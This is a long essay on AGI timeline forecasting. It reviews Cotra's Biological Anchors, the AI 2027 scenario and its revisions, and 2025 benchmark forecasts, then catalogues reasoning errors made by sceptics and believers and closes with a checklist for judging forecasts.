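Elon Musk never accepted the $100,000 bet that Gary Marcus offered him in 2022, and Marcus's later bet with Miles Brundage is also still open. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-standard book, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and turning any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight, and Brundage will give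 $20,000 if it can't.

At those stakes, the bet is good for Marcus if the chance of AI managing eight is below 20/22, or 91%. If Marcus wins, that would show that Brundage was overconfident, but Marcus could win even if he had privately thought AI more likely than not to succeed.

Records like these can be biased against slow forecasts. A prediction of "not before 2032" can fail at any time before then, but it can't come true until 2032. After only a few years, a list of slow forecasts will contain some clear failures and many forecasts that nobody can mark as right yet. Lists of twentieth-century predictions are biased the other way. The 2022 tournament mostly avoids the problem because its questions had fixed closing dates, so forecasts that were too fast and too slow could be scored at the same time. This is one reason to give it more weight than a list of misses by Brooks or anyone else.

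### Biological Anchors

Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, was the most detailed forecast of the early 2020s. It put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. Many people thought this startlingly soon at the time, but sceptics now like to quote it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews what the forecast got right and wrong.

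Cotra treated the question as one about the amount of computation needed to train an AI. The model had four steps:

1. **Estimate how much computation would be enough with the methods of 2020.** Nobody knew, so she took several guesses from biology (the "anchors") and gave each a weight. One was based on the computation the human brain performs. The most extreme was based on all the computation that animals' brains had performed in the course of evolution, nearly all of it by tiny worms called nematodes.
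2. **Estimate how fast better algorithms reduce that requirement.**
3. **Estimate how much computation the biggest project could buy each year**, from how much companies would spend and how much a dollar would get them.
4. **Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.** Each anchor gives a different year, and the chance of transformative AI by 2050, say, is the total weight of the anchors that are affordable by then.

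Much of Cotra's forecast held up well. AI did improve mainly because companies bought far more computing power, and Cotra was close on spending and the price of chips. The odd anchors mattered little because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model that can handle tasks lasting hours or days barely changes the forecast date.

Cotra went wrong on step 2. Her main source was a study of programs that label photographs. In 2019 the best of them needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had needed in 2012 to reach the same accuracy, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra thought progress on a narrow task with a clear score probably overstated progress towards transformative AI, so she assumed a slower rate of about 1.3-fold a year. The actual rate for leading language models was about threefold a year.

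About a third of that error came from Cotra's adjustment and the rest from the study itself. Later research found that measured progress in algorithms can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Labelling photographs to AlexNet's standard was an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, whereas training the best language model is a hard task. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on the algorithmic progress part of her forecasting model.

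In a simplified version of the model, suppose AGI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of the largest training run in 2020. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, reaching that level takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Inputs | Growth from chips and spending | Growth from algorithms | Effective compute, per year | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
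| Only chips and spending corrected | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8-fold | 3-fold | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Cotra's own date was later than the date in the first row, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became very large. In 2023 Davidson, who also wrote the report on starting probabilities, published a version that allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Its median was 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

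People had spotted the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that a complicated model could depend on one or two guesses, such as those about algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for safety, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also objected that her forecast was too certain because she had entered the key growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now predict.

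Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different criticism, that researchers would look for a new approach if the current one was going to take until the 2050s, so AGI would come sooner either way. His conclusion has held up better than Cotra's, though the new approach he expected hasn't appeared, unless one counts the reasoning models of 2024.

No one can score the corrected date of 2030 for accuracy. Correcting the growth rates doesn't confirm the anchors, and AGI may need far more than a 10¹²-fold increase in effective compute, or something besides computation. The growth will also slow. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute will have grown by a factor of about 10^10.8 by the end of 2030. If it then grew only 1.44-fold a year, the worst slowdown considered earlier, it would reach 10¹² in about 2038. The date would slip past 2050 only if AGI needed about 10¹⁴. That is 100 times more, a small difference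 given that Cotra's anchors differed by a factor of more than 10¹⁰. So a sceptic can accept every correction and still doubt AGI by 2050, but must now argue that AGI needs more than the model's central guess.

### "AI 2027"

The best-known fast forecast is the scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and improves itself very quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the same forecasters assessed the scenario's first year and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, a development predicted to take two years would take about three.

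AI 2027's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. It predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. Time horizons, however, grew almost exactly as fast as the scenario required.

The authors have since revised their dates in both directions:

| When | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | The group's new model puts superintelligence at about 2034 | Later |
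| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is mid-2028, down from late 2029 | Earlier |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Much earlier |

The rows concern different milestones. The 2034 date was Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence, though some news reports presented it as his median for AGI, which he had recently put at around 2030. Coding counts as fully automated when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

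Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change to new models doing well and to their own shorter estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% horizon he thought full automation required from three years to one. That cut was a judgement, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. In August they added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue.

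The November revision came from METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI itself has caused a 1.7-fold speed-up, which would be five months ahead of the original scenario. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows the work down.

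Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under the fastest of their models. Changing their minds was reasonable, but a surprise of that size suggests the August forecasts were too narrow, as Cotra's had been. The November forecasts may also be too narrow, and they rely heavily on a report whose most important evidence Anthropic redacted. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less than 50% likely. He worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

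Frequent revisions count against a forecaster only if they were predictable. If these forecasters had moved their dates later every year, as sceptics often say believers do, readers could have discounted the next date in advance. They moved their dates later once and then earlier three times, so readers who expected repeated delays would have been wrong.

### A year of forecasts about 2025

Dario Amodei's forecast about programming was roughly right for his own company, Anthropic, but too fast for most of the world. In March 2025 he said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. That April, Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote 20% to 30% of his company's code, and few firms outside the AI industry came close to 90% by September. In October Amodei said that Claude was writing about 90% of the code on many teams at Anthropic.

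A survey offers a broader check. Around the start of 2025 more than 400 people, most of them with some experience in AI, forecast where things would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results:

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
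| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters expected AGI early, half of them by 2030, and their benchmark forecasts were about right. Their forecasts were too high on one test, too low on two and almost exact on the other two. They were less accurate about effects in the world. Revenue was nearly double what they expected, and public concern rose much less than they expected. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, which they had given only a 30% chance.

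The revenue question was flawed because its starting figure for OpenAI was some months old, and the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from that base, but it rose almost fivefold.

Respondents who expected AGI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to AI Futures Project, Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, came 16th and 41st of 413, and both lost the most ground on RE-Bench, where progress was slower than they expected. Cotra, whose 2020 model now looks about 20 years too late, came third among the 2025 forecasters. A year later she again underestimated the pace of progress, this time on time horizons.

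### Test scores and effects in the world

Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI early predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it late predict. Much of the forecasting record fits this pattern. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament and on the expert panel underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, while Amodei overestimated how quickly ordinary companies would use it. Although the best models top the benchmark rankings, Hong found none that met an employer's standard. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overstated the length of real research tasks AI can handle by a factor of more than 100, even though the scenario was about right on METR's benchmark.

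AI revenue is an exception, because forecasters who expected AGI early underestimated it by half. Customers may be paying for what they hope AI will do, but some users clearly find it valuable already. OpenAI's researchers are short of both computing power and staff, but when the company asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. In answer to a separate question, they said they would give up 40% of their team's staff.

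It may be better to divide the record by how easily someone can check the work and how many people have to change their habits before AI can do it. Mathematics, programming tests and contests need only one good model and a marking scheme, and slow forecasters have been badly wrong about them. Driverless taxis and office work involve regulators, customers and messy instructions, and fast forecasters have missed by more on these, though Brooks shows that slow ones can miss too. This division is a guess from perhaps two dozen forecasts, many of which share a cause, and others would be easy to draw.

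### From 2026 to 2050

Someone who forecasts next year's test scores well doesn't necessarily know when AGI will come. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks, including AI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AGI early and people who expected it late were about equally accurate.

One reason is that forecasters can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they imply for AGI. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil had similar expectations for benchmarks in 2025. Lifland's median date for AGI was about 2031, while Erdil expected it to take decades because he thinks benchmarks are a weaker guide to real work. Benchmark results can't settle that disagreement, even if one of them predicted the results better.

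Still, the errors should move a forecast for 2050 a little. The expert panel's answers imply a 20% chance of recognised AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If progress towards AGI is 1.5 times as fast as the panel assumes, the 24 years to the end of 2050 will bring the progress it expected in 36. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then the panel's figure for 2062, about 56%. If progress is only two thirds as fast, those 24 years will bring the progress it expected in 16, and the chance is about 25%. The panel's forecasts about tests have been too slow by more than a factor of 1.5. AGI also requires the messy work on which fast forecasts have failed, so nobody knows how much of that correction applies to it, but sceptics who use the 40% unadjusted are assuming that none does.

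The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts gave it 9%. If he does, that will count nine to one in favour of the experts, but if he doesn't, it will count only 99 to 91 in favour of the superforecasters.

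## Which reasoning errors do careless sceptics make?

Some errors are specific to one argument, such as the multiple-stage fallacy, predicting that progress will follow a sigmoid without saying when it will level off, and listing failed predictions while leaving out successful ones. The errors below can spoil any argument about AGI, including one that starts from good evidence. Finding one doesn't show that AGI is coming, since people can reach true conclusions by bad reasoning.

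### Near-certainty

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) wrote in the online forum post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* that there was "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years, and put the probability at significantly less than 0.1%. Even if that estimate were right, we could conclude little from it about the chance of AGI by 2050. But few sceptics give a number that low and then defend it at length.

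The logarithmic score shows the risk of giving an event a probability near zero. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of 1 loses nothing, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

| Probability given to AGI by 2032 | Points lost if it arrives | Points lost if it doesn't |
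|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.105 |

If AGI doesn't arrive, 0.1% beats 10% by about a tenth of a point. If it does arrive, 0.1% loses by 4.6 points. So 0.1% is the better of the two only if the true chance is below about 1 in 45, or 2.2%. (Squared errors would hardly separate the two forecasts if AGI arrived, at 0.998 against 0.81, so they are a poor way to judge extreme numbers.)

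Probabilities below 0.1% are sometimes right. Bouchard compares AGI by 2032 with Jill Stein winning the 2024 US presidential election. People could be that sure Stein would lose because they had polls from the final weeks and the results of dozens of earlier elections. Nobody has comparable evidence about AGI. In Davidson's formula, which leaves out everything people have learned about AI itself, a 0.1% chance over seven years requires a first-trial probability of about 1 in 7,000, far below the bottom of his range.

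Bouchard also claimed a confidence of "upwards of 95%" in the figure, which undermines it. If there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a 5% chance of AGI by 2032 in that case, this possibility alone contributes 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is more than 0.1%.

Part of the defence is a strict definition. Bouchard's AGI has to learn from as few examples as a person does, be just as reliable and be as good at having new ideas, and a harder target deserves a lower number. The rest is in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, from November 2025:

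- AI learns too slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of self-play to reach the top level of the computer game StarCraft II, while a human professional needs at most about 23 years, on absurdly generous assumptions.
- More computing power can't make up the difference. By the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation, scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.
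- For many skills the data doesn't exist. Hardly anyone records psychotherapy sessions, for example.

Bouchard adds that the estimate is as high as 0.1% only because of a desire to "herd toward the predictions of other people", and that the real probability might be under 1 in 10,000.

These are decent reasons to doubt that bigger language models will become AGI by 2032, but other routes exist. A commenter under the first post, who also doubts that language models lead to AGI, pointed out that they amounted to a paper or two in 2018 and could do Olympiad mathematics seven years later. The commenter would have accepted an estimate of "<20%". Bouchard answered with slower precedents, such as the four decades between backpropagation in 1970 and the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, and admitted that the estimate for a new approach rested on intuition. Precedents that range from seven years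 to four decades are a good reason for doubt, but they are too varied to support odds of a thousand to one.

Bouchard also asked why no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any field. Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Whether or not the proof contains a new idea, it was very surprising to anyone who thought language models could do little more than repeat their training data.

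As for herding, Bouchard takes some comfort from expert surveys that put the median date for AGI after 2045. But the researchers whose median for HLMI was 2047 also gave it a 10% chance by 2027, a hundred times Bouchard's 0.1% by 2032. The claim that AGI is unlikely by 2032 is easy to defend, and a sceptic who means 5% loses very little by saying 5%.

### "Nobody knows, so nothing will happen"

The safe uncertainty fallacy is to argue that a situation is completely uncertain and then conclude, "Therefore, it'll be fine." Scott Alexander named it in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*.

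His target was Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), in which the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He was writing about human extinction, not about when AGI will arrive, and he expects AI to transform the world, so sceptics about AGI can't count him as an ally.

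The same step is common in arguments about dates, though. Bouchard writes that current AI can't learn from video as it learns from text, that AGI will need to, and that "we have no idea when it will be solved". Someone who has no idea when a problem will be solved can't also be 99.9% sure that it won't be solved within seven years. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Cal Newport similarly argues that superintelligence is far off because nobody knows how to build it.

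Being less certain widens a forecast in both directions. A forecaster whose dates for AGI follow a bell curve centred on 2065, with a standard deviation of ten years, gives AGI about a 7% chance by 2050. If she decides she knows less than she thought and doubles the standard deviation, that chance rises to about 21%, leaving out dates that have already passed. For a believer whose curve is centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of five years, doubling it lowers the chance from 98% to about 83%. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the* made the same point about safety, arguing that real uncertainty should moderate both optimism and pessimism.

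"AGI by 2050" covers AGI from language models in 2029, from a brain-like method in 2044 and from thousands of other routes. Cowen is right that any one detailed future is unlikely, but the probability of AGI by 2050 is the sum of all their probabilities.

Alexander is also wrong when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it 50%. By that rule, a totally uncertain person would give 50% to AGI by 2030, 50% to AGI by 2050 and 50% to AGI by 2100, which implies that it can't arrive between 2031 and 2100. Neither side can get a probability from ignorance alone. Forecasters need some other basis for their estimate, such as base rates, and then need to say how rough it is.

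### Arguing from motive

Companies that want investment have good reasons to talk about AGI. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender emphasise this in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), which calls AGI claims "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". They argue that a vague promise of abundance lets executives collect public money, and that it helped to motivate the US House of Representatives to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

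Even if OpenAI profits from talk of AGI, AGI could still arrive in 2040. Hanna and Bender don't give a date, but people who repeat their argument often do, reasoning that AGI isn't coming because OpenAI profits from the talk. Alexander lists "You're just trying to build hype" among the stock bad criticisms of AI forecasts (Astral Codex Ten).

Someone's motives can be a reason to discount or disregard what they say, but much of the evidence about AI doesn't depend on the word of company leaders. For example, anyone with a computer can check a proof in Lean. Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that the charge of hype is more plausible for company valuations than for customers' spending, because people who use AI every day have some idea of what it is worth to them.

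Not all believers have the same motive. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that dismissing believers in imminent superintelligence as charlatans would be nice but wrong, partly because they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records. Critics have interests too. Hanna and Bender's recommended reading includes their own book, *The AI Con*, but that is no reason to reject what they say.

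Sceptics have a stronger argument about who counts as an expert. In an October 2026 essay in Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists barely questioned how Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had resigned from Anthropic, could know that AI might kill everyone. Ball quotes Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and wants many kinds of expertise.

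Forecasting when AI will do most human work requires knowledge of both AI and the work. Geoffrey Hinton knew as much about neural networks as anyone when he told people to stop training radiologists, but he didn't know enough about what radiologists do.

The subheading of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) goes further and claims that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". That is too strong, because by Todd's estimate company leaders have recently forecast AI progress better than superforecasters have. It would be more reasonable to trust insiders more about what the next model can do and less about how it will affect a hospital. Economists and policy specialists outnumber computer scientists and people from industry on the LEAP panel, and its answers still imply about a 40% chance of recognised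 AGI by 2050.

### Moving the definition

When the commenter under Bouchard's post said that AI had obviously passed the Turing test, Bouchard disagreed and rejected the idea that judges "shouldn't be able to ask harder questions" as computers get better at language. Bouchard suggested that judges include ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, of which the best AI could then solve fewer than 30%. A year later, the winning program in ARC Prize's contest solved 91.25%. If judges can always add whatever AI still fails at, no AI will pass until it has no weaknesses left, and until then someone can always say "it hasn't even passed the Turing test".

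Bouchard has a fair reply. In Turing's own paper, the judge sets the machine a chess problem. In 1985, when no machine was close to passing, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that only an unrestricted test was of any theoretical interest and warned against "cheapened versions". Bouchard is asking for the test Dennett described 40 years ago, so it's hard to call that moving the goalposts.

Sceptics can also say that an old test was a poor measure, so AI's success on it means little. They are often right. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that most benchmarks "have not been validated", meaning nobody has shown that a high score goes with the ability in the test's name. But this reply has a drawback, which a small calculation shows.

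Sceptics who call a test worthless once AI has passed it must also give up whatever they concluded from AI's earlier failures on it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2050 a 30% chance, and thinks AI would pass a certain test by 2026 with 80% probability if AGI is coming by 2050 and 40% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise her forecast to 46% and a failure should lower it to about 13%. If the test is a poor measure, so that the two probabilities are 50% and 45%, a pass raises her forecast only to 32% and a failure lowers it only to 28%.

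Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of a related habit. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he writes that since GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker has seemed at each level to find it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. Pinker holds that intelligence isn't a single quantity, and that any system is good at some problems and bad at others. If so, no single test will settle the matter, which is a good reason to list the tasks in advance, as Gary Marcus did for his bet with Miles Brundage.

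### Who has to prove what

*Beware of non evidence based argumentation* criticises recent short timelines for a "thorough lack of any evidence", using "evidence" in the sense it has in evidence-based policy. The criticism is correct by that standard, because nobody can run a trial on the arrival date of something that has never existed. But nobody can run a trial showing that AGI won't exist by 2050 either, so applying the standard only to believers guarantees that the sceptic wins.

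Alexander illustrates the mistake with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Doctors found no studies on whether the new virus spread between people and told the public there was "no evidence" that it did. There was also no evidence against this, and the virus turned out to spread between people.

Courts need a burden of proof because a judge has to rule one way or the other even when the evidence is inconclusive, but a forecaster can say 30%. Asking for more evidence before believing in a huge change is reasonable, but a low starting probability already has that effect. Someone who starts at Davidson's 8% and refuses to raise that estimate until believers prove their case has applied the same caution twice.

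Schubert makes the opposite mistake. He argues that AI won't take very long to transform the economy unless its revenue growth slows dramatically, and that people who expect such a slowdown "have the burden of proof". Bouchard replied that fast growth could have several explanations, including an investment bubble and narrow AI that is useful but won't lead to AGI. He called extending a trend without knowing its cause "mysticism".

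Anthropic's revenue shows why a forecast that a trend will stop needs reasons, just as a forecast that it will continue does. A commenter on Schubert's essay noted in May 2026 that the revenue had tripled in one quarter, but warned that it would be stupid to project that rate for the rest of the year. By the third quarter, growth had slowed to about 47% a quarter, according to Fortune. That is far below the spring rate, but if it lasted, revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year.

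### The same errors among believers

Believers in AGI also change its definition, usually in ways that make it easier to meet. In 2023 Alexander wrote that GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI", though it later scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale. Hanna and Bender cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. A narrow but very popular product might meet that definition.

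The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four mistakes that make people expect AGI too soon in a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*:

- They treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a line from his brother, compared this to thinking that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the Moon.
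- They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox denies.
- They take names literally. A program that beats people on a "reading comprehension" test may not comprehend anything.
- They assume that intelligence is all in the brain, and that a mind could do without a body.

Some of these arguments have held up better than others. The monkey comparison suited Deep Blue better than it suits today's much broader models. The point about names still holds, especially for a test called ARC-AGI. The claim that intelligence needs a body is disputed in cognitive science, and AI without a body has since done a lot of mathematics, although a body would help with physical work such as plumbing.

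Mitchell's list leaves out the mistake of judging a story more probable because an added detail makes it more convincing, when the detail actually makes it less probable. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active young woman called Linda and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% of respondents chose the second, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

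AI scenarios with dates, characters and company politics have the same effect. Williams describes a popular set of three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after that. Someone who gives the first claim 50%, the second 60% if the first is true, and the third 50% if both are true should give all three together 15%. She can still think AGI by 2050 is likely, because AGI by then doesn't require any of this to happen quickly. Williams separates the direction of each claim from its speed and scale for much the same reason.

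Extending a benchmark trend to all work is probably the most common error on this side. Schubert writes that, on METR's trend, AI might manage month-long human tasks in a few years. He immediately adds that METR's problems are unusually well defined and may not resemble real jobs, but readers who repeat his claim often leave out this caveat. A working month is only about two doublings from a working week, but a month-long programming task with a clear goal has little in common with a teacher's month, which is full of small tasks that depend on knowing 30 particular children. METR's trend is good evidence about AI's progress on the programming task and weak evidence about its progress on the teacher's work.

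### A checklist for any forecast

- What counts as AGI here, and does it only have to exist or also be in wide use?
- What is the probability, and by which date? "Decades away" and a bare median both leave this open.
- If the number is below 5% or above 95%, what evidence could make anyone that sure, and does it allow for the argument being wrong?
- Does the forecaster's uncertainty only ever push the date one way?
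- Would the argument look as good if someone with the opposite interests had made it?
- Which result would change the forecaster's mind, and did they name it before it happened?
- Does the forecaster ask the other side for a kind of proof that their own side doesn't have?
- Does the evidence cover most human work, or only the part that a computer can mark?
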